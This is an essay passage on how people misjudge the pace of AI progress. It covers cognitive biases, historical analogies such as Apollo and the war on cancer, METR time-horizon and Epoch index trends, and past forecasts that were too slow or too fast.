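Even people who can imagine how a technology could improve may not give that possibility much weight if the technology is useless to them today. Instant-gratification bias is the habit of judging a technology by what it delivers at once and discounting what needs further work. Carlini (2025), who studies the security of machine learning, describes doing this in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. When a language model with 540 billion parameters could explain jokes, Carlini thought, "That's cute; tell me when it can do something useful." A few years later, Carlini found language models extremely useful at work. Explaining jokes had little practical value, but it was a sign of what later models might do.

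Clarke told similar stories about older inventions. The chief engineer of the British post office supposedly said that Britain did not need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. Critics of the first cars pointed out that there were no roads outside the cities. They were right, and this was a good reason not to buy a car that year. But people could build roads, so the lack of them was weak evidence that cars would remain unimportant.

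Impatience can also make people put too much weight on the latest release. In March 2025, Carlini and others were struck by how little OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how opinion swung from excitement in early 2025 to scepticism later that year, and then to sudden predictions in early 2026 that an explosion in AI's abilities was imminent. Throughout, AI was getting "a bit more useful every month".

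Present bias is one of two better-known biases that are easy to confuse with this one. In economics, it means giving extra weight to rewards that are available immediately. A simple model multiplies the value of every delayed reward by a number below 1, such as 0.8. A person with this bias takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $88. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because both rewards are delayed and feel like $88 and $80. The bias affects what people want, even when they know exactly what will happen. Someone with present bias could forecast AI perfectly and still put off preparing for the result.

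Exponential growth bias is a mistake about quantities. Something that doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, will reach 512 after five more years. Someone who keeps adding the latest increase of 8 will expect 56, about a ninth of the right answer. When Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people in 1975 to extend exponential series and graphs, it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve the answers.

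Exponential growth bias, present bias or instant-gratification bias may make people underestimate AI, but this is a hypothesis. Wagenaar and Sagaria did not study AI forecasts. One test would be to ask the same people to extend several number series and to predict AI benchmark results for specific dates. If exponential growth bias does make people underestimate AI, those who most underestimate the series should also expect too little progress on the benchmarks.

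People who predict slower growth may also have good reasons to doubt that a trend will continue. Carlini gives the example of NASA, whose share of the American federal budget was 0.1% in 1958. The share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, to about 4%. Another seven years of growth at that rate would have taken it to 160%. Instead, the share fell by half within five years, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

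### Repairs that look easy

A fix can also be easy to imagine but slow to arrive. In *A Bear Case*, a widely read essay on the forum LessWrong, Ruthenis (2025) wrote that language models could produce good ideas but could not tell them from bad ones, so a person had to choose. The models seemed to lack only the ability to recognize a good idea. Ruthenis said this problem had "felt easy to fix since GPT-3.5, or perhaps GPT-2", and concluded that it was not easy.

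This is a reasonable inference. If a repair had an even chance of arriving each year, it would have only a one in eight chance of still being missing after three years, so its absence is evidence that it is harder than it looks. The repair proposed here was also rather vague, because "learn to recognize good ideas" describes the result but not how to get it.

Even people who know the method can be far from success. Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, according to Clarke, and spent £17,000 of government money trying to build a machine. But no workshop of the time could make the parts precisely enough, and computers became practical only with the electronics of the 1940s, more than a century later.

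Turing was also too optimistic about timing, although he recognised the sceptics' mistake. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person would need at most a billion binary digits, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion. Computers had more than enough storage by 2000, but nobody had written such a program. Turing had hoped for a faster method and suggested teaching a simple program like a child. Training a language model loosely resembles this, but no model could hold a convincing conversation until about seventy years after his suggestion.

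*A Bear Case* also made broader predictions, and some have held up poorly. Ruthenis expected reports of AI models innovating on their own to prove misleading or cherry-picked. But the disproof of Erdős's conjecture was a real discovery, no matter how many other problems the model had tried. Ruthenis also thought that models were still about as bad at staying on course through long tasks as GPT-3.5 had been. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures this by the time a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. In January 2026, a forecaster who later joined METR made predictions about software tasks that felt "much too conservative" by the next month, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026). The claim that reliability would come slowly has held up better. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus looked back on 2025 and noted that agents had not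 turned out to be reliable, despite the hype.

One argument in the essay itself judges by immediate results. Ruthenis reasoned that if language models had even the beginnings of real autonomy, the simplest setup of early 2023, a program called AutoGPT, would have revealed it. But Jo's tests of the car wash question showed that a simple setup can miss an ability.

### The first-step fallacy

A reader of *A Bear Case* recalled that people outside the field had dismissed early chatbots because they made the mistakes of a three-year-old, while people on the forum had been amazed for the same reason. The outsiders were comparing the chatbots with adults, while people on the forum were comparing them with earlier programs, which is the better way to measure progress. But a three-year-old will normally grow into an adult, and a program may not improve in the same way.

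Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that a computer that can do the first part of a task will be able to do the rest. One of his examples was a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well, which does not show that it can play the rest. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, adopted the term for the belief that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress towards real intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the Moon. Hubert Dreyfus argued that the unexpected obstacle for AI was common sense.

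In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists this as the first of four fallacies that lead to overconfident forecasts. The second is to assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. The fourth is to assume that intelligence happens only in the brain and needs no body.

The third is the use of misleading names. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that a programmer who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program is supposed to prove. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something. Mitchell applies the same criticism to benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension", because a program can score well on such a test without having the general skill.

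Mitchell has plenty of examples from the history of AI. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within about a year. These forecasters could picture the finished machine, and often had a working demonstration, but badly misjudged the work still needed to build it.

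However, naming the fallacy does not show that a particular step leads nowhere. Mitchell's list of supposed first steps includes GPT-3, which a headline had called a step toward general intelligence. Its successors have since gone from continuing stories to disproving conjectures. Whether or not they reach general intelligence, GPT-3 was a step toward something much more capable. Small steps can also compound. People competing to train a small language model as fast as possible cut the time to a fifteenth with 21 separate improvements, an average speed-up of about 14% each.

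Dreyfus seems to have made the opposite error as well. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reports that he argued a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was an opponent and his summary may be unfair, but engineers had built robots that played the game by the 1980s.

Carlini points out that the Moon comparison is persuasive because physical laws explain why taller towers and better balloons will never get there, so we know it takes a rocket. Nobody has found a comparable law for language models in general. Carlini still expects something fundamental to stop their rapid growth, but admits to having "no earthly idea" what it will be.

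### Habits that correct both errors

Sceptics and enthusiasts can both start by identifying the missing step. "It lacks common sense" and "it just needs to recognize good ideas" are both too vague. Under McDermott's test, the description should still make clear what the system has to do if a meaningless code replaces the step's name. For a system that keeps leaving off the wrong leg when it draws a spider, the step might be to draw an object with a part missing when nearly every training picture shows that part.

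Then they can ask what would count as progress on that step. For the spider, it might be the share of correct pictures each new model produces from a hundred new requests for animals and objects with missing parts. A steady rise would be evidence against the sceptic's view, even if the spider itself still came out wrong. If the share stayed flat after several serious attempts to fix the problem, the enthusiast would have to explain why a supposedly easy fix was taking so long.

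Forecasts of AI progress should also have wider margins of error when they depend on subjective impressions rather than measurements. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists confusion, hallucination, weak agency and poor situational awareness among AI's remaining limitations. The essay cites METR's measurements for the length of tasks that AI can handle, but says only that awareness "subjectively" feels as if it is improving about as fast.

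People who claim that AI has a limit should say in advance what would change their minds. One of several possible limits Carlini offers is that language models can never generate new knowledge. Carlini warns that this one is hard to state precisely because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture, for example, was new to mathematicians, but someone determined to defend the limit could say that the model had only borrowed from number theory.

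The test should also be neither too hard nor too easy. A reader of *A Bear Case* complained that any system able to change Ruthenis's mind would almost be a general intelligence already, which left no intermediate steps to watch for. Another replied that easier tests had often misled people, as when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter expected chess to require general intelligence. Testing the missing step itself avoids both problems, as long as a pass isn't assumed to prove anything about intelligence as a whole.

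Enthusiasts can test a claimed step forward in a similar way. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* argues that when the newest model solves an open mathematical problem, this shows an improvement over earlier models only if they could not have solved it. Giving them the same problem, with as many attempts and as much help, would settle whether they could have.

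## Whether the repair of a failure can be scheduled

Once someone has named the step that an AI system is missing, they can try to predict when researchers will manage it. People have sometimes solved very hard problems by a date they announced years ahead, while their early failures were still on public view. Even so, a striking failure tempts people to predict that the missing step will take a long time.

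### The Moon and cancer

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. The country had about 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. Several of its rockets had blown up on film, and a sceptic could have presented those explosions as showcase failures. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969.

That December, campaigners took out newspaper advertisements asking President Nixon to do the same for cancer. They quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who said, "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, and some of its supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The American cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

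The main difference is that the engineers of 1961 knew the principles. They could calculate a path to the Moon from Newton's laws, and they could use a formula from 1903 to work out how much fuel a rocket needs to reach a given speed. In 1971 nobody had yet found a mutated human gene that causes cancer. The biologist Sol Spiegelman objected at the time that an all-out effort would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

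NASA could also measure its progress. It had to put a person in orbit, join two spacecraft in flight and send a crew around the Moon, and each attempt either worked or didn't. Extra effort helped too, because NASA could divide the work among some 400,000 people. Cancer researchers could run more experiments with more money, but they had no theory for choosing which ones to run.

Parts of the cancer problem did meet these conditions. Doctors already had drugs that held back childhood leukaemia for a while, and they could compare combinations of them in successive trials. Survival rose from under 10% in the 1960s to about 90%.

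People remember the Moon landing because it succeeded, so it cannot show how often such plans work. The Human Genome Project also met all three conditions, and it finished in 2003, two years early. But fusion power shows that people can understand the principles of a technology without knowing how to build it. Physicists have understood the basic reaction for decades. The experimental reactor ITER was due to start running around 2016, but its managers now plan to begin research in 2034.

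### Which AI failures meet the conditions

Letter counting met the conditions well in 2024. Developers knew that models did better when they wrote out the letters, and they could score thousands of answers automatically and train on as many examples as they liked. Mathematics and programming meet the second and third conditions unusually well. A program can check a numerical answer or run a piece of code, so developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed.

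Developers have more trouble repairing a failure when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when the result takes a long time to arrive. Both are true of choosing a new research direction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody has an automatic check for either task, so a developer who wants to improve a model's judgement has to pay experts, who work slowly and sometimes disagree.

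Other failures meet some of the conditions for scheduling a repair. The ring trick that beats superhuman Go programs is easy to measure, and researchers can train against it for as long as they like, but three defences have failed and nobody knows what would work. The remedy for invented facts is known in principle, but developers have a reason to put it off as long as the leading tests reward guessing, so a schedule also depends on whether developers want to fix the failure.

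In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that it had reached the goal. By "intern" OpenAI means a system that does clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, and some of these would be a few days' work for a skilled researcher. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first date is a real success for scheduling, but OpenAI both wrote the goal and judged whether it had met it, and "intern" is far more open to interpretation than a landing on the Moon.

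### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Forecasters who don't know how developers will fix a failure can instead extend a measured trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported the best-known one. It introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes half the time. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

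To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. According to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

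On tasks that take people about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The name "time horizon" misleads people, because it does not mean that GPT-5 could work alone for two hours or do half of everything that people do in that time. Nearly all the tasks involve software and come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. The people METR timed were also new to each task, as a freelance worker would be, and someone who knew the project would have been quicker.

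Forecasts that extend the trend depend heavily on the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. If horizons double every seven months, the leading model at the end of 2026 should reach about 18 hours. If they double every four months, as they have more recently, it should reach about 48 hours. After three years, the faster assumption gives a horizon nearly 15 times as long as the slower one.

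The forecaster also has to assume that whatever drove the trend will continue. Developers have been spending more on computation every year, and Carlini's example of NASA's budget shows how such growth can stop. The time horizon may also be an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

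The measurements also get worse as models improve, because few tasks are long enough to test them. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

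The pace of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves, so someone using the chart to date a milestone can trust its slope more than any point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the differences between people make it plausible that the human times contain a consistent error large enough to shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Even the slope would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, which nobody outside METR can check.

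### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In its statistical model, a score depends on the AI model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Both are estimated together, so models that took different tests can be compared. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

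Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Its trend line, fitted to the data available on 1 September 2026, put a new record in early November at about 168, with a 90% chance of falling between 164 and 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that week. That score is at the top of the range, and the trend line reaches it only in April 2027. The forecast was therefore accurate to within about five months, and the score came earlier than predicted.

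A forecaster two years earlier would have done much worse with the same method. Before reasoning models, the record rose by only about 6 points a year, and extending that line gives about 146 in November 2026. GPT-5 had passed that by August 2025. Epoch AI looked for such a break in four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. A straight line is a good forecast until researchers find a better method. A new method is also the most likely way to fix a stubborn failure, and the line can't be used to predict when researchers will find one.

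### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest with prizes on Hypermind. One question was about MATH, a set of competition math problems that his research group had just released. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. At least one person had told the group that the benchmark was pointless because the problems were far beyond what models could do.

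The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high and wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. In June 2022 a Google model scored 50.3%. Progress that the forecasters had expected to take four years took less than one, and the result was far out in the tail of their forecast for that date.

Steinhardt then registered his own predictions for July 2023, and these did well. The result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range, and the result on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell at the 66th. He had evidently learned something about the pace of progress from one bad miss.

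Other forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it an 8.6% chance. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google achieved gold-medal scores by solving five of the six problems.

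The experts had given the result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. That likelihood ratio favours the experts' view of AI, but one event cannot prove the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast wrong.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI also has a long record of missed deadlines. Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether forecasters should correct for this record, and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that few experts after that said human-level machines were near. The early promises are therefore a weaker guide to later forecasts than their fame suggests. The 2010s offer better examples of missed deadlines.

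In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said that his eldest son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he would not need one. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million self-driving Teslas. In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Urmson's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix.

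By early 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It reports about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads, based on 127 million miles driven through September 2025. The technology works and is an ordinary way to travel in some cities, but most people still need a driving licence because the cars cannot yet go everywhere.

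Self-driving cars met the conditions for scheduling repairs less well than their developers thought. The cars could handle ordinary traffic early on, but the situations that remained were too rare to practise much. Even measuring progress on these is slow, whereas coding benchmarks give results overnight. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars do better, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A software change can also make the earlier miles less relevant.

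In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a widely quoted forecast that proved wrong. He said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. The ten years ended in November 2026. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, about 1,200, and were struggling to fill radiology jobs. Hinton said that year that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

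Hinton has a case on image analysis. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working in the usual way, while doing 44% less reading. But radiologists also choose scans, talk to patients and other doctors, and take responsibility for the result. Many of the approved programs look for only one condition on one kind of image. Hospitals may also order more scans when AI makes them quicker to read. Hinton's step from "better at reading the image" to "no more radiologists" was a forecast about hospitals, for which he had no measured trend.

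In these cases, forecasters have tended to expect too little of AI on well-defined tests and too much of it in workplaces and on roads. Open Philanthropy saw part of this pattern in forecasts it had commissioned from the site Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other indicators.

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected some abilities later than they arrived and others sooner. According to *Through a Glass Darkly* in Asterisk, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could in 2023. Sorting programs are easy to check, and AI can practise writing them without a robot.

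### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasts made since then have missed by less, in both directions. Epoch AI scored a set of predictions for 2025 and found that forecasters had underestimated the best result on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by about 20 percentage points. They had overestimated the best result on SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software. The best score started the year at 72%, and many expected it to end near 90%, because scores usually approach the maximum quickly from that stage. It ended at about 80%. Faulty questions probably don't explain the shortfall, since other checks suggest they make up 5% to 10% of the test, and models had together solved 87% of it.

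*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, had the same benchmark reaching 85% by the end of that August. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the actual score was about 75%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published the same month, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited an argument for very fast progress, under which METR's 50% horizon might already have reached eight hours. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so growth was faster but there was no great jump.

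Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 predictions soon felt too cautious. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that in February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model had come out only two and a half months after one with a horizon of five hours.

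Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. She gives more weight to the model's results on 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. By March her guess for the end of the year had risen to more than 100 hours. A careful forecaster with the best data available had changed her estimate at least fourfold in seven weeks, so anyone predicting a date should expect roughly that much imprecision.

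### Old failures and new ones

Trends describe AI in general, but people usually want to know when one particular failure will be fixed. The failure's age can help them estimate its hazard rate, which is the chance that a problem still unsolved at the start of a period is solved during it.

Imagine 100 failures that developers are trying to fix. Ninety are easy, with a 50% chance of repair each year, and ten are stubborn, with a 5% chance. Nobody can tell which is which by looking. The numbers expected to remain are:

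| Years of effort | Easy failures left | Stubborn failures left | Stubborn share | Chance that a remaining failure is fixed in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 46% |
| 1 | 45 | 9.5 | 17% | 42% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 29% | 37% |
| 3 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 43% | 31% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 59% | 23% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 73% | 17% |

A new failure is probably easy to fix, however absurd it looks, but one that has survived five years of effort is probably stubborn. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A stubborn failure survives a year with probability 95% and an easy one with probability 50%, so each year of survival multiplies the odds that a failure is stubborn by 1.9. Over five years, the odds grow by a factor of about 25, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of almost 3 to 1.

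The table also helps explain why enthusiasts and critics can disagree about the same history. After five years developers have fixed about 89 of the 100 failures. Enthusiasts will point to those, and critics will point to the 11 that remain, most of which are hard to fix. An estimate of the repair rate based only on the fixed failures will be too high for the 11 that remain, while an estimate based on those 11 will be too low for the next new failure.

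The age of a failure is evidence of how hard it is to repair only if developers have tried to repair it. If none have, a failure that is easy to repair can last as long as one that is hard. The age of the seven-legged spider is therefore weaker evidence than the age of the Go weakness, which researchers have seriously tried to repair.

The rates are invented, and the example assumes that they never change. In practice, a new method can raise the chance of repair for many failures at once. Scores on ARC-AGI's puzzles stayed low for years and then rose sharply within months. "Stubborn" in the table therefore means hard for the methods tried so far. Even at a constant 5% yearly chance, more than one in five of the stubborn failures would be repaired within five years.

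### Problems solved without a schedule

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, even though the problem met none of the conditions for scheduling. By the reasoning in the table, it was about as stubborn as a problem can be, because nobody had known the principle of the solution, partly solved versions gave little idea of how much remained, and adding more mathematicians had not helped.

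A forecaster can responsibly name a date when these conditions hold. Otherwise, the forecast should range widely, from soon to never. Cancer research is similarly hard to schedule, since some of its best treatments came from work on the immune system that no 1971 plan had set out.

Forecasters may still be able to predict how many such problems AI will solve, even when nobody can say which. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the 68 open problems that Bloom had chosen for Epoch AI. If each problem had an independent 3% chance of being solved, a forecaster who predicted that AI would solve a particular one would nearly always be wrong, but the chance that AI would solve at least one would be 87%. Insurers similarly estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which. A person who says "AI will not solve this particular problem next year" will usually be right, but will learn very little from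 that about how fast AI is improving.

### Benchmarks on schedule, reliability late

Critics can accept the trend lines and still object that they describe the wrong thing. On this view, developers can schedule progress on tasks that a computer can grade, but most work is not like that, and people want a machine they depend on to fail rarely. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this case with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He calculates that, for the same models, the 80% horizon inferred from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates the real horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

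Naam also reports that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. He attributes the gap to selection, because automatic tests require tasks with a clear right answer and so leave out messier real work.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks about running models. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its own index, tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

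One reply is that reliability comes later but improves at the same pace. METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If both double every four months, then about ten months after GPT-5, a model will complete 80% of tasks of the length at which GPT-5 completed 50%. The wait is longer for stricter standards. The same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at around 30 seconds, nearly three years behind its 50% horizon. METR does not publish such figures, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the result.

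Another reply, which Naam discusses under the heading of impossible tasks, is that some real tasks fail for reasons that have nothing to do with their length. The instructions may be wrong, or an experiment may need data that nobody has. This matters far more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% one. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible and that GPT-5 does the rest as well as it did METR's:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
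|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 137 minutes | 25 minutes |
| The same, with 15% of tasks impossible | 88 minutes | under 5 minutes |
| The same, with 21% of tasks impossible | 70 minutes | none |

At 19% the 80% horizon would be under 40 seconds, which is about as large a fall as Naam found. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation fairly well. If its agents finish nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon must be near that length, which is at least ten times their 80% horizon of 12 minutes. But a model that often fails short tasks that are possible would produce the same figures. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by giving people a sample of the tasks that the agents failed and counting how many they can finish.

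Researchers also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. OpenAI said in its September report that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often, so task difficulty and ability both seem to be rising there.

The best answer to the objection would be steady progress on a fixed set of real jobs. The Remote Labor Index comes close, using projects that freelancers had been paid to do in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The work is too messy for a program to mark, so people judge whether a client would accept the result. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 41.3% for that model, against 18% to 21% for the others it compares. The best score has grown more than sixteenfold in about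 a year, although a critic could fairly say that a freelancer who failed on most projects would not stay in business.

The two sides make different, testable predictions. If reliability merely lags, the ratio of benchmark horizons to horizons in real work should stay roughly constant as both grow, whereas if Naam is right, it should keep rising. His evidence that it is rising covers five months, and OpenAI and Google have only begun to publish the figures. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures where agents speed up the company's research and where they remain uneven. Another two or three reports on the same kinds of task would do more to settle the question than new screenshots of failures.
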